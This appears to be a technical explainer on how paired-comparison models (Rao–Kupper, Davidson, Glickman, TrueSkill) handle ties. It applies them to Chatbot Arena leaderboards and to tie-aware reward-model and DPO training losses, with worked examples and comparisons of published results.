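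Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) explain in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* that two equally strong items tie with probability ν / (2 + ν), where ν is the model's tie parameter. That probability is 31% here. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) calls Davidson's model "gated". One can picture a rater who first decides whether to name a winner and, if so, chooses between A and B with the usual Bradley–Terry odds.

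The two models disagree most about mismatched pairs. If both parameters are set so that equally strong items tie 30% of the time, the predicted tie rates are:

| Score difference | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 24% | 28% |
| 2 | 13% | 22% |
| 4 | 2% | 10% |

Lee's Chatbot Arena votes fit the steeper decline in Rao and Kupper's formula somewhat better than Davidson's. Given Lee's 21% tie rate for closely matched models, Davidson's formula predicts 17% for the median pair and Rao and Kupper's predicts 14.5%, but the actual median was about 11%.

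### How ties change the estimated difference

The same 100 votes give three different score differences, depending on how the analyst treats the ties:

| Treatment of the 30 ties | Score difference | A's share if raters had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.588 | 64% |
| Count each as half a win | 0.405 | 60% |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.449 | 61% |
| Davidson | 0.588 | 64% |

Davidson's estimate matches the one from dropping ties because, in his model, the odds of a win for A over a win for B depend only on d. With one pair, the parameter ν can account for any number of ties, so the 45 votes for A and 25 for B determine d. In Rao and Kupper's model, the ties affect the estimates of both the threshold and d. A higher threshold makes decisive votes more one-sided for the same d, so it accounts for part of A's 45–25 lead, and the estimate of d is smaller.

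Some statisticians consider Davidson's result a flaw. Edwards compares two records with the same points, counting a tie as half a win. In one, a player wins 48 games and loses 24, and under Davidson's model the player is twice as strong as the opponent. In the other, the player wins 32, loses 8 and ties 32, and under the same model is four times as strong. Edwards argues that frequent ties between two players suggest similar strength, so they should narrow the gap. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the player with the second record is 2.5 times as strong as the opponent.

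As with Elo updates, letting ties narrow the gap between scores is reasonable only if the ties reflect similar quality. If most ties come from easy questions, it makes more sense to let the decisive votes determine the scores.

The last column of the table suggests a test. Each treatment implies what would happen if the same raters had to name a winner. Under Rao and Kupper's model, removing the threshold would send 16 of the 30 ties to A. Under Davidson's, ties would split in the same proportion as the other votes, so 19 would go to A. Two experiments described earlier had both a forced-choice form and a form with a way to avoid choosing, so their results can be compared with these predictions:

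| Share for the leading option | Kidney patients | Dot comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Actual forced choice | 83% | 72% |
| Predicted by half wins | 77% | 70% |
| Predicted by Rao–Kupper | 81% | 70% |
| Predicted by Davidson, or by dropping ties | 89% | 72% |

Rao and Kupper's model comes closest in the experiment with kidney patients, and Davidson's comes closest in the one with dots. The calculation pools easy and hard pairs in both experiments, which can distort the predictions, so neither result shows conclusively which model is better. A designer can run the same test by showing a random half of the raters a form without the tie button.

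### Why the match with dropping ties breaks down

With three or more items, Davidson's model can give different scores than dropping the ties would, because it uses one ν for all pairs and can't fit each pair's tie rate separately. Firth and colleagues show that the best fit depends on the overall number of ties and each item's points, counted as its wins plus half its ties. The scores are therefore chosen so that each item's predicted points match its actual points, which means ties now affect the scores.

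In this invented example, three language models meet in pairs, with 100 votes per pair:

| Pair | First model wins | Second model wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| A and C | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| B and C | 60 | 25 | 15 |

If the analyst drops the ties, A scores 0.13 higher than B, because A won 80% of its decisive votes against C and B won only 71%. Under Davidson's model, B scores 0.05 higher than A. With a tie counted as half a win, B has 117.5 points (95 wins and 45 ties) and A has 115 (75 wins and 80 ties). The model predicts about 31 ties between A and C, but there were 50, and the extra ties move A's score closer to C's.

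When every pair has the same number of votes, Davidson's model always ranks items in the order of their points, whatever the value of ν. Edwards calls this property consistency and notes that Rao and Kupper's model doesn't always have it. He proposes estimating the scores first, counting each draw as half a win, and fitting the tie parameter afterwards so that it can't affect the scores.

An analyst who wants ties to have no influence on the ranking should therefore drop them explicitly. Davidson's model ignores ties only when there is a single pair to compare, so it would not keep them from influencing a leaderboard.

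### Versions with normal noise

Glenn and David had already used a threshold in 1960, seven years before Rao and Kupper. They added it to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which resembles Bradley–Terry but assumes that perceived differences follow a normal distribution. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1,

P(A wins) = Φ(d − η) and P(B wins) = Φ(−d − η)

The 45/25/30 example gives d = 0.274 and η = 0.400. These numbers are smaller than Rao and Kupper's only because the scale is different. Both models predict a 61% share for A under forced choice. *A comparison of two scaling procedures in paired-comparison experiments involving ties* examines a variant that replaces the normal curve with an arc sine transformation, which is easier to calculate by hand. The variant gives 60.5% for these votes.

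TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for matching Xbox players, uses the same idea. Each player's performance varies around their skill, and a game is a draw if the two performances differ by less than a "draw margin". The operator usually sets this margin from the expected draw rate instead of estimating it along with the skills. On TrueSkill's default scale, where one player's performance has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, a 10% draw rate between equally skilled players corresponds to a margin of 0.74 points. Anyone applying TrueSkill to preference votes should measure the tie rate first, because the wrong draw rate will distort the skill update after every draw.

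### Tie parameters for each model

A single tie parameter assumes that any two equally matched models tie equally often. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al., 2024) found that this doesn't hold for the human votes on Chatbot Arena, where both classic models predicted ties poorly when fitted with a single parameter.

Their factored tie model lets the parameter vary from pair to pair. A separate parameter for every pair would be too many, since 100 language models form 4,950 pairs, and some of those have few votes. Each language model instead gets a small set of tie factors, and the factors of two models together determine how readily they tie. The simplest model of this kind has one factor g per language model and uses

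tie threshold for A and B = g_A + g_B

This takes 100 parameters for 100 models. A model that gives short, standard answers might have a high g and tie often with all the other models. More factors can represent more specific patterns, such as two groups of models that tie often within each group but rarely between groups.

The factored version reduced the error in predicted ties per pair from 103.5 to 16.8 on the paper's measure, a factor of about six. The error in each model's overall rates fell by two orders of magnitude. The result for pairs is more informative, because giving every model its own tie factor lets the fit match each model's total number of ties almost automatically, even if it predicts individual pairs badly.

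Bakshi and colleagues found higher tie rates between related models. One tie factor per model can't represent this, because the sum of two models' factors is the same whether a model is paired with a related model or an unrelated one with the same factor. Representing it requires extra factors, or a term that applies when both models belong to the same family.

### Tie thresholds for each rater

Raters also differ in how readily they answer "tie", as García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana illustrated with personal boundaries. The simplest way to allow for this in Rao and Kupper's model is to replace η with a separate threshold for each rater.

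Leaving this out biases the scores. Suppose A's true lead is d = 1 and two raters perceive it in the same way, but one has a threshold of 0.3 and the other a threshold of 2. They each judge the pair many times:

| Rater | A wins | B wins | Tie | A's share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 76% |
| Threshold 2 | 27% | 5% | 68% | 85% |
| Both together | 47% | 13% | 40% | 78% |

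The true difference d is 1. A model with one threshold, fitted to the combined votes, estimates it at 0.88, and dropping the ties from those votes gives 1.28. Only the model with two thresholds recovers the true value.

The table also shows how to tell the two classic models apart. Under Rao and Kupper's model, a rater who ties more often gives the stronger response a larger share of their decisive votes, because only large perceived differences pass a high threshold. If raters differed only in Davidson's ν, they would all give A the same 73% of their decisive votes. A designer can split raters into high and low tie-rate groups, give both groups the same pairs, and compare how often their decisive votes go to the stronger response. A clear difference favours the threshold model, provided the two groups are equally competent.

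A rater who has judged only 20 pairs hasn't provided enough data to estimate their threshold reliably. The usual solution is to estimate all the thresholds together and pull the uncertain ones toward the average. The same model can account for a habit of choosing the left response by adding a constant to that response's score. Chess statisticians add a similar constant for the player with the white pieces.

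Some forms have more than three answers, such as five-point scales with "slightly better" on either side of the tie. Agresti (1992) extended tie models to such scales. In the threshold version, a rater who perceives a difference between η and a second, higher threshold answers "slightly better", and one who perceives a larger difference answers "much better".

### Ties that depend on how strong both items are

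Davidson's and Rao and Kupper's models use only the difference between the scores, so two excellent responses have the same chance of a tie as two terrible ones with the same score gap. This isn't true in chess. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, analysed 19,453 tournament games between players whose ratings were within 200 points of each other. After adjusting for the rating difference, he found that draws were more likely when the players' average rating was higher, especially among the strongest players. One plausible reason is that strong players make fewer mistakes for their opponents to exploit.

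Glickman's model adds a parameter β₁ to Davidson's formula, which changes the weight of a tie to

ν × exp((1 + β₁) × (a + b) / 2)

When β₁ = 0, this is Davidson's model. Strong pairs tie more often than weak pairs if β₁ is positive, and less often if it is negative. β₁ does not affect the odds of a win for one item against a win for the other.

Ties between AI responses could become more or less common as the models get stronger. On factual questions, two strong models will often both be right and tie, while two weak models may make different mistakes. But if the form has a single tie button, two weak models may also tie often because both answers are useless. Counting "both bad" separately makes the estimated β₁ easier to interpret.

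### A constant tie weight

It's easy to write down a tie model that assumes a strong effect of this kind without meaning to. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *EmoPrefer*, compared AI-written descriptions of people's emotions in videos. To rank the systems that wrote them, they used votes from AI judges, including ties, and this formula:

P(tie) = β / (θ_A + θ_B + β)

Here θ is the strength of a system, equal to exp(score), and β is the same for every pair. To get the probability that A wins, replace the β in the numerator with θ_A, and for B, with θ_B. The formula is like Davidson's, except that the weight of a tie does not grow with the strengths of the two systems. If β = 1, two systems with strengths of 1 tie 33% of the time, while two with strengths of 4 tie 11% of the time, although both pairs are evenly matched.

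In Glickman's terms, this is β₁ = −1, the opposite of the pattern in chess. The table shows the tie rates for two equally strong items when each model predicts 33% at a score of 0:

| Score of both items | Constant weight (β₁ = −1) | Davidson (β₁ = 0) | Glickman's model with β₁ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 58% | 33% | 23% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 16% | 33% | 45% |

The constant weight also affects the ranking. The best fit makes each system's predicted number of outright wins equal its actual number, so a tie earns a system no more than a loss. If every pair of systems has the same number of votes, a system with 50 wins and 50 losses ranks above one with 45 wins and 55 ties. Under Davidson's model, the second system ranks higher, with 72.5 points against 50.

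Testing the formula on one pair wouldn't reveal the problem, because it fits the 45/25/30 example perfectly and gives the same score difference as Davidson's, 0.588. The formula goes wrong when the same β is used for pairs of different strengths. Multiplying β by √(θ_A × θ_B) fixes this by turning the formula into Davidson's.

However, a constant weight is reasonable for "both bad" answers, because two strong responses should rarely both be unacceptable. Frick and colleagues use the formula with β = 1 for these answers, and Rho and Lee use it for raters who reject both responses. The formula would therefore suit a form on which most "ties" were really rejections.

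### Checking the fit

No tie model can be tested on a single pair of items. The shares of wins, losses and ties add up to 100%, so only two of them can vary freely, and a score difference and a tie parameter can match any values of those two. With three items there are six free shares and three parameters, and with ten items there are 90 free shares and 10 parameters, so the model can fail to fit the data.

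The most useful check is to compare actual and predicted ties for each pair. With n votes and a predicted tie rate p, the standard error of the count is about √(n × p × (1 − p)). A gap of more than two or three standard errors is hard to explain by chance unless there are many pairs. For the three language models above, Davidson's model gives:

| Pair | Actual ties | Predicted ties | Gap in standard errors |
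|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 33.5 | −0.7 |
| A and C | 50 | 30.9 | 4.1 |
| B and C | 15 | 30.6 | −3.4 |

One tie parameter is clearly too few here. This also casts doubt on the model's ranking of B above A, since the excess ties between A and C lowered A's score.

The pattern of the gaps determines what to add to the model. If they grow with the average score of the two items, Glickman's β₁ may help. If they are concentrated in certain language models or raters, those need their own tie factors or thresholds. If they differ by prompt type, as they would with many easy questions, each type needs its own parameter. If raters judge accuracy, tone and safety separately, each criterion also needs its own parameter. If ties among mismatched pairs are rarer than Davidson's model predicts, Rao and Kupper's may fit better.

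Extra parameters always improve the fit to the training votes, so the final comparison should use held-out votes. The factored model of Ameli and colleagues overfitted when each language model had 20 tie factors. It matched the training votes closely but did worse on held-out ones.

A fair comparison also scores every model on the same outcomes. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model did worse than three simple rules, which dropped each tie, split it, or counted it as a win for both sides. The paper calls this result "unexpected". It compared the models using WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data, and a check of simulated results against real ones. The ties came from algorithms that performed about equally well on a dataset, not from human raters.

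Part of the explanation may be that the simple rules never have to predict a tie. In the 45/25/30 example, a perfect model of all three outcomes has an average log loss of 1.07, compared with 0.65 for a perfect model of the decisive votes alone. The second loss is lower because there are only two outcomes to predict. To compare Davidson's model with dropping ties, an analyst can score both on only the held-out decisive votes, using Davidson's predicted odds between the two kinds of win. The analyst can then compare Davidson's tie predictions with a baseline that gives every pair the overall tie rate. If Davidson's model can't beat that baseline, the score differences aren't helping to predict which pairs tie.

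## Reward model and DPO losses that include ties

If a statistical model assigns a probability to every answer a rater can give, the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's answer can serve as a training loss. To compute this loss, a reward model needs its scores and one extra number, the tie parameter. DPO can use the margin it already computes from the language model's probabilities.

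### How wins and ties move the margin

Chen and colleagues call their two versions DPO-RK, after Rao and Kupper, and DPO-D, after Davidson. Let m be the reward margin, with the chosen response first if the pair has one. DPO-RK uses the tie threshold η:

loss for a win = log(1 + exp(η − m))

loss for a tie = log(1 + exp(η − m)) + log(1 + exp(η + m)) − log(exp(2η) − 1)

The loss for a win is the standard DPO loss with η subtracted from the margin m, so the chosen response needs a larger lead for the loss to be small. The loss for a tie is the sum of the losses for a win by each response, plus a term that doesn't depend on m. A tie therefore has the same effect on the scores as one win for each response.

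DPO-D uses Davidson's formula, with ν as Chen and colleagues define it:

loss for a win = log(1 + exp(−m) + 2ν × exp(−m / 2))

loss for a tie = log(exp(m / 2) + exp(−m / 2) + 2ν) − log(2ν)

In their first experiments, Chen and colleagues set exp(η) to 3 (η ≈ 1.10) and ν to 1. Either setting gives two responses with equal scores a 50% chance of a tie. The table compares the gradients with those of plain DPO and the half label. A negative gradient raises the margin and a positive one lowers it.

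| Margin | Win, plain DPO | Win, DPO-RK | Win, DPO-D | Tie, half label | Tie, DPO-RK | Tie, DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.27 | −0.52 | −0.38 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.29 | −0.27 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 4 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

Plain DPO treats a tie entered with a nominal winner as a win, so it pushes the scores of two equally good responses apart even when the model already scores them equally. The other losses pull the margin of a tied pair back to zero, DPO-RK most strongly and DPO-D more gently. DPO-D also keeps widening the margins of pairs with a clear winner after plain DPO has almost stopped.

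In the earlier example, a reward model scored A 1.5 and B 0.5, and the rater answered "tie". One step with the half label shrank the margin from 1 to 0.54. The same step shrinks it to 0.27 with DPO-RK's loss and to 0.76 with DPO-D's. If the rater had chosen A, the margin would have grown to 2.05 with DPO-RK's loss, 1.76 with DPO-D's, and 1.54 with the ordinary loss.

### Where the ties in the experiments came from

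Four studies test losses of this kind, and they define ties in very different ways:

| Experiment | What counted as a tie |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, translation and summarization | The two responses with the closest automatic scores among eight |
| Chen and colleagues, a second translation dataset | Two translations that different metrics ranked differently |
| Chen and colleagues, mathematics | Two answers to a problem that the model solved in all eight attempts |
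| *TODO* | Two responses with the same GPT-4 quality score |
| Liu and colleagues | Two responses that a language model called a tie |
| *PLC-DPO*, training | Two responses with the same score in UltraFeedback |
| *PLC-DPO*, check on MultiPref | A pair on which "tie" was the most common human answer |

Only the experiment in the last row uses ties from human raters, and it scores them with a finished model instead of training on them. In the other experiments, a program or a language model labeled the ties, so the results don't reflect the errors that human raters would add by answering "tie" out of haste or uncertainty.

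### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues first trained with plain DPO on clear pairs, those with a definite winner by automatic scores. The margins rose steadily, and on Chinese–English translation learning settled after about 500 batches. They then added tied pairs, labelling one response in each as the winner. Margins on the clear pairs grew much less than before, and margins on the tied pairs hardly grew. The loss rose on ties as it fell on clear pairs, and both translation and summarization got worse.

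The nominal winner of a tie differs little from the loser, so the model learns no general rule that would raise the margins on tied pairs. Whatever it learns from one tied pair is wrong for the next. DPO-RK and DPO-D avoided this problem, which comes from treating ties as wins. When trained on the same mixture of clear and tied pairs, both performed about as well as plain DPO trained on the clear pairs alone.

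DPO-RK and DPO-D also kept models closer to the reference model. This closeness is usually measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. Chen and colleagues trained models with several values of β and compared performance at each level of divergence. At the same divergence, DPO-RK and DPO-D performed better than plain DPO trained on clear pairs. Adding ties to plain DPO's data also kept the model closer to the reference model, but made it perform worse.

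Chen and colleagues explain this effect by working out which model would fit the data perfectly. On a tied pair that model has a margin of zero. Since DPO's margin compares each response's probability with its probability under the reference model, a zero margin means

p(A) / p(B) = p₀(A) / p₀(B)

If A and B are tied and the reference model is twice as likely to write A as B, the trained model should be too. Ties train the model to keep the reference model's ratio between the two probabilities, which a clear preference would train it to change.

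The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper adds two experiments in which the tie-aware losses improved performance and also kept the model close to the reference model. On ALMA-R-Preference, a set of Chinese–English translations, Chen and colleagues found that both losses beat plain DPO on every metric when each method used the best of five β values. The tie-aware models also trained on extra pairs that plain DPO didn't receive, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the losses from that of the extra data. The ties here are also pairs on which the metrics disagree, much like a rater's tie between a complete answer and a kind one. A target margin of zero is a compromise on such pairs, and one response may still be better for a particular reader.

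The other experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, solved 70.9% of the test problems before preference training. The tie-aware losses again outperformed plain DPO. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to problems that the model solved before training and still solved afterward. That fits the theory, because two correct solutions to the same problem form a tie, which trains the model to leave both alone.

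### Whether the model can recognise a tie

A loss can keep performance steady without teaching the model which pairs are ties. Chen and colleagues therefore used the margins to sort held-out translation pairs into clear and tied. Half of the pairs were ties, so calling every pair clear would give 50% accuracy. These are the results at β = 0.1 with Rao and Kupper's formula:

| Training | All pairs | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
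|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO on clear pairs | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Plain DPO on clear and tied pairs | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK on clear and tied pairs | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |

Of the 13-point gain from the first row to the last, about 7 points come from including ties in the data, even when each tie is assigned a nominal winner, and about 6 from changing the loss. However, accuracy on clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%. DPO-D, which uses Davidson's formula, reached 73.8% overall, with 79.6% on clear pairs and 67.9% on ties.

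A larger β made recognition worse. At β = 1.0, DPO-RK classified only 58.5% of the pairs correctly. Chen and colleagues suggest that strong regularization toward the reference model makes it harder to learn to rank responses.

The spread of the margins shows the problem with plain DPO more clearly than their average does:

| Training, β = 0.1 | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
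| Plain DPO on clear pairs | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Plain DPO on clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK on clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D on clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The number after ± is the standard deviation. Plain DPO's average margin on ties is close to zero only because large positive and negative margins cancel out. For most ties, it gave one response an almost 100% probability of being preferred. DPO-RK's margins on ties were nearly all small.

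These results seem to conflict with *Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, in which Moya and colleagues report that adding ties to plain DPO helped. But the two groups used different kinds of test data. Moya and colleagues saw the largest gains on data that reversed the spurious patterns of the training data, where a model that had learned less from those patterns was bound to do better. Chen and colleagues tested translation and summarization without such a reversal, so weaker learning from clear pairs lowered performance.

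### TODO, a similar loss with a lower threshold

*TODO* arrives at the same loss as DPO-RK, with the threshold written as α and set to 0.5. Two responses with equal scores then have a 24% chance of a tie, about half the probability Chen and colleagues assumed.

The paper's opening example shows why ties matter even in data that supposedly has none. UltraFeedback contains two answers to a question about Ninette de Valois. Both call her a dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, and both have a quality score of 8.5. One adds "Confidence: 95%", and a popular version of the dataset lists that answer as the winner. An appendix reports a considerable share of ties in common preference datasets and in human votes from chat arenas.

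The team built training sets of 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% were ties, so a set with 30% ties had 6,000 fewer clear pairs than a set with none. It trained two mid-sized language models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, with DPO and with TODO. TODO predicted preferences more accurately than DPO on 1,500 held-out pairs and on RewardBench. It also did better on MT Bench, which tests conversation over several turns, and on general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

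TODO beat DPO even when the training data contained no ties. The tie loss plays no part in that result, so the benefit must come from the threshold, which requires a larger lead for every recorded winner. Chen and colleagues point out that DPO-RK without ties is the same as DPO with a fixed offset, an existing method. To measure what the ties contribute, a developer should therefore compare TODO with and without ties at the same α, rather than compare it with plain DPO.

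The accuracy tests also can't show whether TODO detects ties, because the 1,500 held-out pairs all had a winner. With α = 0.5, a tie is never the most likely of the three outcomes. At a margin of zero, each response has a 38% chance of winning and a tie has a 24% chance. A tie is less likely at any other margin.

### How much a reward model loses without ties

A reward model can use DPO-RK's loss directly, with its own scores in place of DPO's. Liu and colleagues, who used the two running replies as an example of a near-tie, proposed this in 2024. Their argument concerns the size of the margins. Assume that raters follow Rao and Kupper's model and flip a fair coin whenever a form doesn't let them answer "tie". An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited forced-choice labels will then learn the margin

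learned margin = m + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) × exp(−m)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ × exp(−m))]

where m is the true margin and θ = exp(η). The logarithm always has the opposite sign to m, so the learned margin is too small. The error never exceeds log((1 + θ²) / 2θ), however large the true margin is.

How serious this is depends on how often raters tie:

| Chance of a tie when the scores are equal | True margin 0.5 | True margin 1 | True margin 2 |
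|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.94 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.61 |

For small margins, the relative error is about the square of the tie rate in the first column, so the model loses a quarter of the margin at a 50% tie rate but only 4% at 20%. Liu and colleagues call the bias substantial because 83.6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF have estimated margins between −0.6 and 2.94, where the correction is large relative to the margin. This is true for high tie rates, but the error is modest at the rates common on Chatbot Arena once "both bad" votes are excluded.

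The bias also never changes which response scores higher, so a system that generates several responses and returns the highest-scoring one would be almost unaffected. Reinforcement learning does depend on the size of the margins, because it balances a higher score against a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Shrinking all the margins by 9% has about the same effect as increasing that penalty by 10%, and developers usually tune the penalty anyway.

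Liu and colleagues also offer a correction for existing datasets without ties. Training keeps the forced-choice labels but predicts them with

P(rater picks A) = P(A wins) + ½ × P(tie)

so that the scores themselves keep their full margins. The correction requires a value for θ, about which a dataset without ties contains little evidence. It also assumes fair guesses. If raters choose the longer response in 70% of ties, the corrected model inherits their habit, and the correction can even enlarge it by stretching every margin.

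In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues had open-source language models mark ties in an ordinary preference dataset. Models fine-tuned with the tie-aware loss consistently did better than those fine-tuned with the Bradley–Terry loss. Liu and colleagues name the lack of human-labelled ties as the main limitation of their work.

### Inferring ties that nobody recorded

Many existing datasets have no tie labels, and collecting them again would be expensive. The method in *PLC-DPO* estimates during training whether each recorded preference is correct ("clean"), reversed ("flip") or a tie. It gives every pair three weights that add up to 1, based on the margin of the model in training:

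z = (m − average margin) / standard deviation of the margins

A high z raises the "clean" weight, a low z raises the "flip" weight, and the "tie" weight is largest relative to the other two when z is near zero. The averages follow recent batches, so they change as the model learns. The loss then uses these weights to combine three terms: the plain DPO loss with the recorded winner as the preferred response, the same loss with the recorded loser as the preferred response, and log(1 + exp(|m|)), which pulls the margin m toward zero. Training begins with plain DPO and returns to it for pairs on which no weight is clearly larger than the others.

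In the stress test described earlier, the training data included equal-score pairs, each with a randomly chosen winner. The figures below are average win rates against plain DPO trained on the same data, as judged by a reward model on three sets of prompts (AlpacaEval 2, UltraFeedback and Vicuna). A win rate of 50% means no improvement over plain DPO.

| Share of injected ties | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
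|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.8% | 58.3% |
| 5% | 45.1% | 60.7% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 68.5% |

RE-PO allows only for the recorded preference or its reverse. PLC-DPO's lead over plain DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as ties were added. Plain DPO probably got worse with the added ties, so the table shows that they harmed PLC-DPO less, not that they improved it.

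Its "tie" weight seems to contribute little to this. Removing the tie option from a smaller model lowered its average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip option lowered it to 51.6%. Those runs used ordinary UltraFeedback data, where ties matter less than in the stress test, but the weights on injected ties support the same conclusion. A model trained on the original data gave injected ties an average "flip" weight of 0.194, compared with 0.127 for the other pairs. The "tie" weights differed little, at 0.094 and 0.084.

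The formula for z may explain this. A pair's z measures how far its margin is from the average margin, which is usually above zero once the model has learned to prefer the recorded winners. If the average and standard deviation are both 1, a pair with a margin of exactly zero has a z of −1. PLC-DPO counts this as evidence of a reversed label, although a tie should have a margin of zero. Treating a tie as a reversed label still weakens the push toward its nominal winner, so the method can protect the model from the tie without identifying it.

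The response to human ties was weaker still. On MultiPref pairs it had not been trained on, PLC-DPO gave an average "tie" weight of 0.081 where the raters were unanimous, 0.090 where they disagreed, and 0.100 where "tie" was their most common answer. These averages are in the expected order, and with more than 10,000 pairs the differences are too consistent to be chance. But the gap of 0.019 between the highest and lowest is far too small to identify individual ties. Developers who can still choose the annotation form should let raters record ties instead of planning to infer them later.

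### Choosing the tie parameter

The tie parameter describes how often raters tie when two responses are equally good. This isn't the overall tie rate, which also covers pairs with a clear difference and is therefore lower. In the first of the two invented batches, raters answered "tie" on 60% of the equal pairs but only 30% of all pairs. If T is the tie rate on equal pairs,

η = log((1 + T) / (1 − T)) and ν = T / (1 − T)

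| Tie rate on equal pairs | η for DPO-RK | ν for DPO-D |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 1.39 | 1.50 |

A developer could set the parameter in these steps:

1. Take only answers that mean the responses are equally good, leaving out "can't judge" and "both bad".
2. Estimate T from equal control pairs. Without them, fit η or ν to the human answers together with the scores of a reward model, as one more trainable number.
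3. Adjust T if the training set has a different share of ties than the raters gave. For DPO-D this is simple, because keeping only half of the ties halves ν. A rate of 30% on equal pairs then becomes 18%.
4. Train with this value, a lower one and a higher one, and compare the results on held-out human answers.

A rough estimate is probably good enough for predicting winners. *TODO* reports that performance changed little for α between 0.1 and 0.8, which corresponds to tie rates of 5% to 38% on equal pairs. The size of the margins depends more on the estimate. In the example with 45 votes for A, 25 for B and 30 ties, the margin that minimises DPO-RK's loss is 0.41 with η = 0.5, 0.45 with the fitted value of 0.65, and 0.61 with η = 1.10.

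This affects how far DPO moves the model from the reference, since larger target margins require larger changes in probability. A developer who changes the tie parameter should therefore retune β and compare models at a similar KL divergence from the reference. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of the new parameter may come from weaker or stronger regularization.

### Checking that the model recognises ties

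The test needs held-out pairs that humans have judged, including ties and clear winners. Several raters should judge each pair, because a single "tie" may reflect one person's high threshold for stating a preference. The simplest check is whether margins on ties cluster around zero, with a much smaller spread than margins on clear pairs. The average alone is misleading, as plain DPO's 0.7 ± 13.2 shows.

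Accuracy on ties depends partly on T. If the developer labels each pair with its most likely outcome, the model can predict a tie only when T is above one third. With T at 50%, DPO-RK predicts a tie for margins within 0.85 of zero and DPO-D for margins within 1.39. With T at 20%, neither ever predicts a tie, however well it has learned. For any T, the developer can instead measure how often a randomly chosen tie has a smaller absolute margin than a randomly chosen clear pair. The result is 50% for a model that can't tell ties from clear pairs and 100% for one that separates them perfectly.

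The predicted probabilities should match the raters' answers too. Suppose the model gives 200 held-out pairs a tie probability of about 45%. Raters should have tied on about 90 of them. If they tied on only 50, the tie parameter is too high or the model is giving small margins to pairs that have a clear winner. Control pairs in which one response contains a known error help to distinguish these two causes. A model that gives these pairs margins near zero has learned to ignore real differences, perhaps from raters who missed such errors and answered "tie".

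The developer can also check ties between a long response and a short one. If the longer response has the higher score in most of them, the model still has a length bias, even if the margins are small. The developer should also train a baseline on the same pairs with half labels. Half labels need no tie parameter, so DPO-RK or DPO-D is worth the extra tuning only if it predicts human answers better than the baseline or performs better at the same KL divergence.

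## Counting ties in rankings, significance tests and agreement scores

Researchers also use human votes to rank finished models, test whether one model's lead could be due to chance, and measure how closely an automatic judge agrees with people. Each calculation needs a rule for ties, and the same votes can give quite different results under different rules.

### How Arena counts a vote without a winner

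The *FAQ* for Arena (formerly LMArena) explains that votes feed a Bradley–Terry model, which has no outcome for a tie, but doesn't explain what happens to ties. In December 2025 Arena published *Arena-Rank*, the software behind all its leaderboards. The included example loads public votes with four possible values ("model_a", "model_b", "tie" and "both_bad") and fits Bradley–Terry scores to them directly, so the software must either turn the last two values into numbers or discard them.

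Arena very probably still counts both a tie and a "both bad" vote as half a win for each model. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the AI platform Hugging Face, a user quotes older code from the site that gives model A 1 point for a win, 0 for a loss, and 0.5 for either kind of vote. Bakshi and colleagues also label half wins as Arena's method in their 2026 analysis.

Votes without a winner are common enough for the rule to matter. Suppose two models have the overall tie and "both bad" rates from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 18.7% and 17.0%, and the stronger one wins 66.5% of the decisive votes:

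| Counting rule | Stronger model's share | Rating gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each for ties and "both bad" | 61% | 75 |
| Half a win each for ties, drop "both bad" | 63% | 91 |
| Drop both | 66.5% | 119 |

Half wins bring the two ratings closer together, although Tang and colleagues found that ratings predicted later votes better when draws didn't change them.

Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) state how they count ties in *3D GameDev Arena*, a ranking of coding agents. People played two browser games that different agents had built from the same specification, and could prefer either game, call a tie or reject both. Ties and "both bad" votes each count as half a win for both agents, and skipped comparisons don't count. This rule is simple, but it treats a rejection of both games as evidence that the agents are equally good. Even the best agent earned less than two thirds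 of the points for working features, so players may often have been comparing two broken games.

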